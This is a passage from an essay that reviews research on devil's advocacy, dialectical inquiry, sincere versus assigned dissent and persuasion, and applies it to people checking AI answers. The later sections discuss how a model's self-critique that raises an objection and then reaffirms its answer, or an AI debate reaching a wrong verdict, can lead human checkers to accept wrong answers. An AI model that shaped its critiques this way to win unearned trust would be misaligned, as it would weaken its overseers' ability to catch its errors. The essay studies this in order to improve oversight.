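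Profit results are some of the better evidence for assigned opposition, because a profit figure is harder to dispute than a panel's opinion of a plan. But profit doesn't measure how often students catch bad advice. A student could make more money by using good advice better, without getting any better at spotting bad advice.

Counter-plans did especially badly when Cosier and John Aplin tested them on working planners. They mailed a case and a committee's report on it to planners at the United Way of America, a charity, and asked them for a plan. The planners who received a counter-plan produced the most consistently low-rated work, which the judges thought far too cautious. Simko objects that each planner worked alone, without the argument that dialectical inquiry is supposed to provoke.

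### What happens in groups

Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry have produced their best results in groups that argue in person. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of MBA students analyse a business case using either one of these methods or consensus. Management academics then judged the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at revealing assumptions.

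Part of the explanation may be that consensus groups make poor use of what their members know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with what its members had produced individually. Groups that used either form of opposition did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

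The result also held for managers, which matters because students may be unusually willing to play along with a procedure. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning. Groups that used opposition again made better decisions than consensus groups, and their members reported rethinking their own assumptions and recommendations more. This time, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy did equally well.

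As the managers gained experience with their methods, they made better decisions, re-examined their assumptions more, liked the process better and needed less time. This happened with consensus as well as with opposition, so some of the improvement was probably just practice at making such decisions. Still, there was no sign that the managers had started treating the methods as a formality, which a sceptic about assigned dissent might have expected.

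Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, compared assigned opposition with an expert-based approach rather than with consensus. Some groups met face to face and others worked through computers. Groups using devil's advocacy considered more solutions and chose a better recommendation than groups using either dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. Groups on computers also considered more solutions than face-to-face groups and were happier with the process, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree.

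The benefits of assigned opposition don't always carry over to online groups. Fjermestad (2005), in *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, compared dialectical inquiry with a constructive form of consensus in online groups whose members took part at different times. The two kinds of group made equally effective decisions, but members of the dialectical groups thought they had evaluated the problem more deeply. Similarly, Cosier's students had found conflicting advice helpful without becoming more accurate.

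Other limits come from the make-up of the group. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) studied groups whose members started with different information, so nobody could see the whole problem alone. Devil's advocacy improved the decisions, but they warn that the benefit may shrink when the important information is harder to bring together. They recommend devil's advocacy only for teams that already have strong habits of critical thinking.

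Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the mistake of putting more and more money into a losing option. They asked people individually how they would divide money between two options, then formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed. A devil's advocate reduced the mistake in groups whose members had disagreed from the start. This complicates the claim that belief doesn't matter, because the devil's advocate had real disagreement to draw on.

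### Better decisions and less contented groups

Members of consensus groups tend to be happier with their decisions. In the 1986 experiment, they were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of the group's decision. The middle managers in the 1989 study also accepted consensus decisions more readily, even though those decisions were worse.

Chanin and Simko (1991) got the opposite result in *The Boundaries Extended* when they repeated the 1986 design with a business game instead of the written case. They tested 16 four-person groups of students and eight of managers. Participants were more satisfied with both forms of opposition than with consensus and, according to Chanin and Simko, found the structured debate exhilarating.

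| Experiment | Decisions with opposition, compared with consensus | Reactions with opposition, compared with consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986 | Better, as rated by judges | Less satisfaction and acceptance |
| Schweiger and colleagues, 1989 | Better | Less acceptance |
| Chanin and Simko, 1991 | More long-term investment with dialectical inquiry | More satisfaction |
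| Fjermestad, 2005 | No difference with dialectical inquiry | Less acceptance and willingness to work together again |

The 1991 result is weaker than it looks. There were only two groups of managers for each method, and the measure of good planning was how much a team spent on plant and on research and development. Such spending may reflect long-term thinking, but it doesn't necessarily make the company more successful.

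In a company, reluctance to accept a decision is a real problem, because the people who made the decision often have to carry it out together. Someone checking a model's answer doesn't have to stay on good terms with a colleague whose plan has just lost. Being slower to accept can be an advantage for a checker, provided it applies mainly to wrong answers. We can't tell from these experiments whether it does, because the researchers measured acceptance of the group's own final decision, and people accepted the better decisions less.

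### The dispute over what the experiments tested

Ian Mitroff, Mason's main collaborator, didn't accept that Cosier had tested dialectical inquiry. Mitroff and Mason saw it as a way for people with a stake in a problem to discover new options through heated debate. Handing a student two documents and asking for a prediction left out both the stake and the debate. Chanin and colleagues similarly questioned comparing conflict within a group with conflict inside one reader's head. Cosier replied that medicine would have made little progress if doctors had dismissed every study that didn't use real patients in real settings.

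Chanin and Shapiro also thought Schwenk's 1982 combined condition was not new, since a proper dialectical inquiry would have included criticism of the plan from the beginning. If they were right, the early experiments had compared devil's advocacy with a dialectical inquiry that lacked one of its main parts.

The order in which people read two texts may also influence their judgment. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, examined the prediction tasks that Cosier and Schwenk favoured and found signs that the order of presentation could affect the results. If readers give extra weight to whatever they read last, a counter-plan will seem more persuasive when it comes second than when it comes first, regardless of its content. Schweiger and Finger also raised serious questions about how earlier researchers had put both methods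 into practice.

Researchers sympathetic to Mason got different results. Chanin and Shapiro put 200 business students into 51 teams, which ran competing firms in a game for 12 simulated quarters. Teams using dialectical inquiry earned an average return on investment of 14.4%, compared with 12.2% for teams left to organise themselves. The differences between devil's advocacy and each of the other two approaches weren't consistently significant.

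Two years later, Chanin and colleagues ran the game with 24 teams and four methods, which were the dialectical method, devil's advocacy and two structured ways of pooling opinions without conflict. All six dialectical teams finished in the top half of their industries, compared with three of the six devil's advocacy teams. The dialectical teams' average return was 16.1%, against 13.8% for devil's advocacy. That gap is about 1.5 standard deviations, a very large effect for a change in how people run meetings. One reason for caution is that the teams were competing with one another, so dialectical teams won some of their customers from firms using the other methods, which widened the gap between the averages.

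Schwenk tried to settle the argument with meta-analysis, which puts the results of different experiments on a common scale and averages them. This can reveal a modest effect across many small studies, even when no single study is convincing. *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Schwenk found that devil's advocacy was more effective than an expert's report alone.

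The literature is still split between Mason's side and Cosier's. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed the 52 studies published since Mason's. Case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. The results depend partly on whether people participate actively or only receive the material. The field studies involved practising managers and a leader, whereas the experiments mostly used students and left leadership out.

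Mitroff's objection to the laboratory versions is serious for questions about companies, but the feature Mitroff disliked makes them useful for questions about AI oversight, where a checker usually does sit alone with two pieces of text. In such experiments, a critique generally helped more than a counter-plan, which is a reason to try showing a checker specific objections to an answer before adding a full argument for a different one.

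## The case that assigned dissent becomes a ritual

Most experiments that favour assigned opposition compared it with no opposition. When Charlan Nemeth compared it with sincere disagreement, it did worse.

Nemeth blames the advocate's pretense rather than the arguments. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she said that people start to rethink when they find that somebody believes something very different, which is "sort of like a smack on the head". They can't argue with someone who is pretending. An appointed critic will keep objecting whatever people reply, so they have less reason to think hard about the reply than they would with a sincere opponent, who may give way to a good answer.

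Assigned dissent can also leave a group falsely confident that it has weighed every angle, according to *Conviction by Proxy*, a practitioner's essay from Before the Meeting. The essay suggests that this may be worse than never hearing the objection.

### The same words from a believer and from an appointee

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*, Nemeth describes her two experiments, both published in 2001. In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering by choosing one of eight bands, the lowest "$1 to $75,000" and the highest more than $525,000. Nemeth had tested the case beforehand and expected everyone to favour a low award, and all the participants chose less than $150,000.

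Each participant read scripted messages that appeared to come from three other people. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted them, separated people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read, and noted which side each thought supported. For example, a participant who had chosen a low award might write that such injuries usually heal, which supports that choice, or that the pain could last for years, which counts against it.

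People who faced the sincere dissenter had the most ideas of their own and thought about both sides. Those who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of the award they had started with. Nemeth concludes that this second group was convincing itself that its initial award had been right.

That conclusion is based on comparing a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. In this account, Nemeth doesn't report whether the devil's advocate made people more defensive than having no dissenter did. That comparison matters more for someone checking a model's answer, because the usual alternative to an assigned critique is no critique.

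In the second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it matters what people know about the advocate's real opinion. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. One member was working for the researchers and typed the same scripted comments in every condition. The other members believed one of four things about this person:

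- The dissenter held the view sincerely, and nobody had asked for it.
- The dissenter was a devil's advocate whose own opinion they didn't know.
- The dissenter was a devil's advocate who really agreed with the majority.
- The dissenter was a devil's advocate who really believed the objections.

Participants then wrote as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers scored the number and quality. Only people who had faced the sincere, unprompted dissenter came up with more solutions, and theirs were also more creative. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate made a significant difference, whether or not people knew what the advocate believed.

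The surprising result came from the advocate who believed the objections. This person held the same opinion as the sincere dissenter, as everyone knew, and typed the same words. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked for the objections, and that removed the benefit. If the result is right, a company can't solve the problem by giving the role to a real sceptic. Nemeth's after-the-fact explanation is that people treat anyone in an assigned role as acting, even when that person means what they say.

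Nemeth gives the direction of these results in her account but not the number of participants or the size of the effects. That matters most for the finding that the three advocates did equally badly, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. The researchers counted thoughts and solutions, and neither problem had a right answer, so there were no errors to catch. A jury that thinks about both sides is presumably more likely to notice a mistake, but the experiments didn't test that.

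### Groups that really disagreed

A team of German psychologists used tasks closer to catching errors. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) examined what information groups look for once they have a favourite option. Groups often ask for information that supports the favourite, which is a poor way to find out that it's wrong. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option, and in others one person disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

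Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent the one-sided search, and confidence accounted for an important part of the effect. That makes sense, because people who are less sure of a choice have more reason to look for evidence against it, and a colleague who is only playing a part gives them little reason to doubt it.

The team also studied hidden profiles, problems in which each member knows only some of the facts and the facts that everyone shares point to the wrong choice. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline. Candidate C was clearly best on the full set of facts, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six points about each candidate, three good and three bad for C and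 four good and two bad for each rival. The group could find the right candidate only by pooling what its members knew.

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but all preferred wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

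Groups in which everyone agreed talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the facts, while groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes and mentioned 71%. In one group that agreed, members compared preferences and stopped without mentioning any facts. So sincere disagreement helped even when every member was wrong, as Nemeth would predict. The researchers formed the groups according to what people already preferred, so the assignment wasn't fully random, and they didn't include a devil's advocate for comparison.

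Another experiment that year did test assigned roles on hidden profiles. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, gave 28 groups of three students four decisions to make, such as which apartment to rent. In half the groups, each member had to argue for one of the three options for three minutes, whatever they really thought. They then switched to another option, and then to the last. The group then talked freely and decided. The other groups only had a discussion.

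The groups with assigned roles mentioned 60% of the facts, compared with 53% in the other groups. By the third and fourth decisions, they were also clearly better at bringing out facts that only one member knew. But their decisions were no better. On the three hidden profiles, groups of both kinds found the best option only 7% of the time, and no group found it unless someone had preferred it from the start. When most members had agreed beforehand, the group chose the majority's preference 91% of the time. The number of privately held facts mentioned in discussion had no detectable effect on the choice.

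This is close to a pure case of ritual critique, because the procedure changed what people said but the groups made much the same choices as they would have without it. But with only 14 groups of each kind, the experiment had about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement, so it can't rule one out.

In the experiment on losing investments, Greitemeyer and colleagues found that a devil's advocate did reduce the mistake in groups whose members already disagreed. The advocate may have given people with real doubts an excuse to voice them.

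This is compatible with the older results in favour of devil's advocacy, including Schwenk's finding across many experiments that it improves on an expert's report alone, because an assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. The hidden-profile result also concerns a difficulty that a lone reader doesn't have. Group members have to get facts from one another, whereas a person reading an answer and a critique has both texts in full.

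### How institutions tame their dissenters

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States went deeper into the Vietnam War. His *Atlantic* article *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) asks what had happened to the officials who doubted the policy. Many had stayed and spoken up, and their colleagues had made them feel at home, which Thomson called the "domestication of dissenters". His own superior liked to call him "my favorite dove", or something close to it, and he admits he enjoyed feeling accepted.

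The main example is George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department. When Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. They asked him to speak his piece from time to time, but the escalation continued. Thomson assumes Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and the others felt good because they had given the case against the war a full hearing.

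Ball believed the dissent he voiced. In the oral history interview *George Ball*, Ball (1971) recalled that even in 1963 he had found no sympathy for his view that the country ought to get out of Vietnam. His position was like that of the believing advocate in Nemeth's second experiment. Everyone could know that he meant what he said, and his role as devil's advocate still let them hear him without reconsidering. President Johnson joked about the role when Ball left the government, telling the guests in *Remarks at a Farewell Ceremony Honoring Former Under Secretary of State* that he had never known the Devil to need an advocate.

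Dissenters who want to keep their influence also hold back some of their own objections. Thomson describes an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials stay quiet on one issue so that people will listen to them on the next. Ball's memory of his own tactics fits this description. In a second interview, he said that challenging decisions already taken would have been futile and would have made people doubt everything else he was arguing.

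Irving Janis drew on Thomson's account in *Groupthink*, where he lists two conditions that a domesticated dissenter had to accept. The dissenter must not take his doubts outside the group, and he must not challenge the basic assumptions behind what the group had already decided. A critic who keeps to the second condition can argue about which targets to bomb but not about whether bombing will work, so he can't question the assumptions that Mason designed dialectical inquiry to bring out.

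Janis also describes how a procedure can ease people's consciences even when no one dissents. At Tuesday lunches in 1966, President Johnson's advisers chose bombing targets in North Vietnam by weighing four factors, including the danger of heavy civilian casualties. Janis admitted that his evidence was scant, but he suspected that having this danger on the checklist helped the advisers feel morally justified.

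Sincere dissenters didn't always get a real hearing either. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to tell the planners why he opposed it. When Fulbright finished, Kennedy went on to the next item without asking anyone to respond. At other meetings, Kennedy let the CIA's representatives answer each doubt immediately, so nobody found out who else shared it.

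The Catholic Church has used both assigned and sincere critics. It created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 and abolished its traditional form in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it instead asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument and judged it irrelevant. In the Spirituality & Health article, Nemeth speculates that Hitchens still made the examiners more careful.

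Some armed forces and intelligence services employ people to contradict their colleagues. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas surprised Israel. Having a permanent critic therefore doesn't guarantee that an organization will avoid a shared false belief, though we can't tell from one failure how many smaller mistakes the unit prevented. Red teaming, in which one team tries to defeat another's plan, is also common. Nemeth thinks it usually has the same weakness as devil's advocacy, because the opponents don't have to believe what they argue.

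These cases show how taming works, but they are weak evidence of how much it matters. We can't rerun the Vietnam War with a silent Ball, and Thomson concedes that the war might have got worse faster without him. The historians and psychologists who describe such cases also start from disasters, since a meeting in which a devil's advocate quietly stopped a bad plan gives them much less to write about.

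### Ritual as a virtue

One workshop method treats formality as an advantage and even puts it in the name. Ritual dissent comes from the management consultant Dave Snowden, who is best known for the Cynefin framework, a scheme for matching methods to kinds of problem. It usually works like this:

1. Small groups sit at separate tables, and each one works on a proposal and chooses a spokesperson.
2. The spokespeople move to other tables and present their proposals for a few minutes without interruption.
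3. Each spokesperson then turns round to face away from the table, or puts on a mask, and listens in silence while the people there attack the proposal as hard as they can.
4. The spokespeople return to their own groups, which revise the proposals. They may then go through the process again with a different table.

People who use the method say that turning away removes the personal hostility. The critics don't have to see the spokesperson's disappointment, and the spokesperson, who isn't allowed to reply, can take notes instead of preparing a defence. Every proposal gets the same treatment, so nobody gets a reputation for being difficult. This addresses a problem that *Before the Meeting* describes, which is that sincere dissenters are disliked for something that benefits the whole group.

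The method seems to break Nemeth's rule, since it forbids the argument that she thinks gets people to reconsider. But the critics in ritual dissent have no script. They are told to attack, but they choose objections they can see for themselves and probably believe some of them. The authors also have to address the criticism afterward, which Johnson's advisers never had to do with Ball's.

The evidence for ritual dissent consists mainly of facilitators' experience. A proper test would compare the revised proposals with proposals from groups that spent the same time in ordinary discussion, and have judges rate them without knowing which were which. The experiment with rotating roles resembles the method in one respect, because the researchers rotated the roles partly to stop people identifying with one option. Its participants shared more facts but didn't make better decisions, which is a reason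 not to treat a lively workshop as proof that the method works. However, unlike groups using ritual dissent, they didn't go away and revise a proposal.

### When the critic is a machine

A model's self-critique is a clear case of assigned dissent. The developer asks for it, as the reader usually knows, so the existence of a critique is no evidence against the answer. When a person objects without being asked, the objection is some evidence even before we hear the details, because that person has looked at the same facts and come to a different view.

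The conditions in Nemeth's second experiment have rough counterparts among AI critiques. A model that lists objections to its own answer but leaves the answer unchanged resembles the devil's advocate who really agrees with the majority. A second model told to find fault resembles the advocate whose own opinion nobody knows. A second model that worked on the question separately and arrived at a different answer may come closest to sincere dissent, since nobody asked it to disagree. If people respond to machines as they do to each other, replacing self-critique with a second model's critique will make little difference unless the second model worked out its own answer.

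People checking a model's answer may not respond as Nemeth's participants did. Those participants had already stated a position, and the dissenter challenged it in front of others who shared it. A checker normally hasn't written the answer and isn't embarrassed to agree with a machine's criticism of it. The checker may therefore have no position to defend, and the defensive thinking that Nemeth found might not appear.

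Tufano and colleagues suggest that programmers finish their own review before seeing the automatic one. Judging first keeps a checker's search independent of the critique, but it may also make the objections easier to dismiss, because a checker who has already approved an answer has a decision to defend.

A machine's critique is also easy to ignore because the machine has no social standing. A colleague who believes in an objection may raise it again next week, and Nemeth thinks this persistence is part of what makes sincere dissent work. People can scroll past a machine's critique without embarrassment, and they may pay less attention to the hundredth than to the first.

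Nemeth allows that one assigned exercise comes close to genuine dissent. She told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm where people who have decided to buy a stock must then spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and answer questions about it. She thinks this helps because writing the memo makes people see the drawbacks of their own choice. The exercise looks like a human version of self-critique, but when a model writes the critique, the person checking its work misses the benefit of writing it, even though that person is the one who needs to think.

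At least one toolmaker has treated Nemeth's findings as a limit on what a model can offer. Product on Purpose's *Authentic Dissent*, a set of instructions for an AI assistant, tells the assistant to help people find and protect real dissenters instead of presenting its own objections as authentic. The guide acknowledges that the evidence comes from human groups. I think this precaution is sensible for a decision such as whether to merge two companies, but applying it to every kind of checking would be a mistake.

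The experiments varied the sincerity and the quality of dissent separately. Nemeth kept the arguments the same and changed whether the speaker meant them. In the pilot-selection experiment, all the disagreement was sincere, but only some groups had a member who favoured the right candidate. Having such a member raised the success rate from 26% to 62%, a larger gain than sincere disagreement had produced by itself. Participants could not settle the question in either experiment by looking something up.

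A checker can often verify an objection, as with the critique of the "Minecraft Steve" summary or a report of a bug that a programmer can reproduce, and then it makes no difference whether the model "meant" it. Sincerity matters more when the reader can't verify the objection, as with the exam problem about the integral. If a tutor had worked through that problem and disagreed with the model's answer, the students would have had a reason to doubt the answer, even if they couldn't follow the tutor's working.

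## The case that stated objections win trust they have not earned

A stated objection could make a wrong answer more convincing, because the reader sees a doubt raised and apparently dealt with. That would do more harm than a critique people ignore, which wastes their time but leaves their verdicts unchanged. Trial lawyers have long disagreed about whether to mention weaknesses in a client's case. Some avoid it, while others think that bringing up a weakness first strengthens the case and makes the lawyer more believable.

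Persuasion researchers had tested the idea in more than a hundred experiments by the end of the 1990s. They measured whether people agreed with a message, and usually weren't interested in whether it was true.

### Objections answered and objections left standing

A one-sided message gives only reasons for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions something against it. For example, a leaflet promoting flu vaccination might mention that the injection makes some people feel ill for a day. Researchers call the leaflet refutational if it answers this objection, for instance by explaining that flu is much worse, and nonrefutational if it leaves the objection unanswered.

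Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, published a meta-analysis of these experiments in 1999 and repeated the averages in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Messages that answered an objection were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of .08 across 42 studies. Messages that mentioned an objection without answering it were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of −.05 across 65 studies.

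These effects are small. If half of all readers end up agreeing, a correlation of .08 means about 54% agree after the message with the answered objection and 46% after the one-sided message. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) found the same ranking of persuasiveness across 17 messages, so the pattern doesn't depend on the wording of one leaflet.

Admitting a weakness doesn't seem to be enough to win people over. O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, two-sided messages gained credibility only when they answered the objections they raised. In advertisements, unanswered objections raised credibility, perhaps because people expect advertisers to hide faults, but they didn't make the advertisements more persuasive.

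The averages are also a poor guide to any particular message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed all 107 studies together and found an average correlation of −.002. That average combines two opposing effects, so it is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks. They also calculated that the correlation in a new study would probably fall between −.28 and .27. In a new setting, a two-sided message could easily do noticeably better or worse than a one-sided one.

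The amount of evidence in a message had a larger and more consistent effect, with an average correlation of .225. Answering an objection usually adds reasons to a message, so some of its persuasive effect may come from those reasons rather than from the apparent honesty.

### Inoculation

The psychologist William McGuire studied how people respond to an objection they have already seen answered. He compared this earlier exposure to vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for a strong one.

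In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) used health beliefs that students hardly ever questioned, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. Some of the 168 students read a text that raised two objections and refuted both in detail. One objection was that yearly visits would swamp medical services. These students then read a strong attack on the belief and rated their agreement with the belief on a 15-point scale.

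| What students read | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| An attack | 9.94 |
| Supporting reasons, then an attack | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack using the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack using new ones | 9.96 |
| Refuted objections and supporting reasons, then an attack using new objections | 11.25 |

Refuting an objection in advance removed nearly all its later force. The refutation gave no protection against new objections unless students had also read supporting reasons. But *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*, a study of vaccine misinformation, cites a later meta-analysis in which refutations protected people about equally well against objections they had and hadn't seen.

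Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 participants, who read the attack two to seven days after the refutation. Refuted objections again protected beliefs better than supporting reasons or no preparation did. The reason is still unsettled. *Argument refutation training as explanation for the mechanism of resistance* (2025) proposes that people learn from the example how to refute an argument, then refute later attacks themselves.

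Inoculation makes a belief more resistant to attack, which is different from making people believe it more. Students who read only the refuted objections, with no attack afterwards, averaged 11.30 on the belief scale, slightly below those who had read nothing. McGuire points out that the beliefs started near the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise.

The damage might therefore come some time after the checker reads the critique, when a colleague or a failed test raises the same doubt and the checker thinks it has already been answered. But McGuire's students were defending beliefs they had held for years. A checker has usually only just seen the model's answer, and inoculation may not work as well on such a new belief.

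### The risky form of self-critique

Suppose a tenant asks a model whether a lease allows them to leave on one month's notice. The model says yes and cites clause 6. In this invented case, the answer is wrong because clause 14 requires two months from every tenant. The self-critique could take either of these forms:

- Clause 14 mentions two months' notice and may override clause 6.
- Clause 14 mentions two months' notice, but it applies only to business tenants, so the answer stands.

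Both versions correctly name clause 14, but only the shorter one gives the tenant a reason to read it. The longer one explains why the clause doesn't apply, which gives the tenant a reason to skip it and may lead them to dismiss it if they notice it later.

If persuasion research carries over to AI, an unanswered objection should make people accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, so they would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. The objections were unanswered in the critiques that Saunders and colleagues showed to labelers, and in the arguments against the answer to the integral in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. The labelers who saw critiques rated the model's summaries lower, as this account predicts.

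A self-critique that ends by reaffirming the answer should make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. If the average effect from the persuasion studies applied to wrong answers that people accept about half the time, people would catch roughly eight fewer errors in every hundred. Developers could produce this kind of critique without intending to persuade anyone. If they ask a model to look for problems and report its conclusion, the report will end with reassurance whenever the model misses the error or explains it away.

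### When the explanation comes from an AI

Several recent experiments test parts of this mechanism, though none of those described here used a self-critique that ended in reaffirmation.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had 628 people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggested pilates. An ordinary explanation listed the advantages of pilates, while a contrastive one stated that many people would choose resistance training, which might build muscle better, but that pilates did more for flexibility.

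The contrastive explanation is close to a message that raises an objection and answers it. The researchers set the AI to be wrong on about 29% of the characters, and people followed 58% of its wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation. When people chose an exercise first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs, they followed 59%.

The last figure is more troubling because earlier experiments found that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide for themselves first. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this benefit may have disappeared because explanations aimed at a person's own choice "seemed more persuasive". They didn't test ordinary explanations given after a decision, so this interpretation depends on comparing their result with other researchers' experiments.

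People followed bad advice 58% of the time whether they saw a contrastive explanation, which conceded a point to the alternative, or an ordinary one. This counts against the strongest version of the pessimistic case. But whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative was an even worse exercise, so the comparison never included the right answer. The wrong suggestions were also the exercises that untrained people were most likely to pick, so some participants would have chosen them without any advice. The advice still did harm, since people chose the right exercise for the characters the AI got wrong 14% of the time with the AI and 29% without it.

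Contrastive explanations did help people learn. In a later test without the AI, people who had read them before deciding got 47% right, compared with 39% for those who read ordinary explanations. A developer who measured only learning would have good reason to adopt them.

A debate can mislead people more seriously when it comes with the wrong verdict. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking system in which two teams of AI agents argue over whether a claim is true, using evidence from Wikipedia, and AI judges pick the winner. On the claim that flushing a toilet with the lid up releases germs into the air, one team cited research on airborne droplets and the other replied that nobody had shown direct harm. The judges sided with the first team, so a reader of the transcript sees objections raised, answered and overruled.

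The researchers recruited 200 people and assigned 25 to each condition. They warned everyone that some explanations might be unreliable and paid bonuses for correct judgements. When the system's verdict was right, the debate raised readers' accuracy on false claims from 63.6% to 80.4%. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements when the verdict was wrong. Articles from Snopes, a professional fact-checking site, gave the correct verdict.

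| What people read with the claim | False claims the system called true | True claims the system called false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.6 | 68.8 |
| The AI debate | 42.0 | 52.0 |
| The Snopes article | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| Both | 68.0 | 75.6 |

Adding the debate to the Snopes article lowered readers' scores on the false claims by 13 points, though people who read both still did better than people who read neither.

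The system was right about 349 of the 448 claims in the researchers' collection. If readers performed as they did in the experiment, the debates would raise their accuracy across the whole collection from about 65% to 73% but make them much worse at catching the system's mistakes.

Han and colleagues didn't show anyone the verdict alone or with a one-sided explanation, so the debate may have added little to readers' belief in the verdict. The experiment shows that a text full of objections doesn't protect people from a wrong conclusion, but it can't show that the objections made the conclusion more convincing.

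Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, studied objections to people's own views. They asked 130 people in Japan about two moral dilemmas: whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Each person then read a counterargument from GPT-4o to whichever answer they had given. About 32% reversed their judgement in the first dilemma and 37% in the second.

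The same model gave opposite arguments to people with opposite opinions. These dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so the changes of mind are evidence that the model influenced people, not that it improved their judgement. People who found the decision difficult were more likely to change their minds, but general trust in AI didn't predict who would. People checking an answer they barely know enough to judge may be similarly easy to influence.

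The results are evidence against the idea that people always hear out a machine's objections and then ignore them. But Tamura and colleagues didn't include a comparison group that read human arguments or one that answered the question twice without reading any, so they can't say how many of the reversals were due to the AI. The objections also attacked the person's answer without then defending it. A critique that did the same to a model's correct answer might cause false alarms.

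In *Immunizing with information*, Weiler, Matt and Hess (2021) applied inoculation to a chatbot's weaknesses. They warned some of their 558 users beforehand that the chatbot often failed to handle requests. After it failed, the warning made those users less likely to give up on it. That may be reasonable, since a failure is less informative when people expect it, and these users could see that the chatbot had failed. A checker who becomes equally forgiving, however, may not notice the next failure.

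A direct test would give people the same answers, half of them wrong, with one of four texts: a plain explanation, an unanswered objection, an objection followed by a reaffirmation of the answer, or a one-sided explanation as long as the objection and reaffirmation together. If stated objections win unearned trust, people will accept more wrong answers with the reaffirmed objection than with the long one-sided explanation. Matching the lengths of these two texts would separate the effect of the objection from the effect of giving more reasons.

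### When candour is a good sign

People have good reasons to trust someone who admits weaknesses. A builder who says an estimate could be too low if the foundations are damp probably knows something about foundations, and risks losing the job by saying so. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* treats answering objections as part of arguing responsibly, and welcomes the finding that it also persuades. If careful people answer objections more often than careless people do, readers who trust writers more for doing so will usually be right.

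Readers can also judge the answer to an objection for themselves. The same paper notes that the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments widens when people examine a message closely. A tenant who looks up clause 14 will find that the model's reply is false, and the critique will have helped by showing where to look. The danger is greatest for readers who can't check the reply, or who see no need to check because the model has given one.

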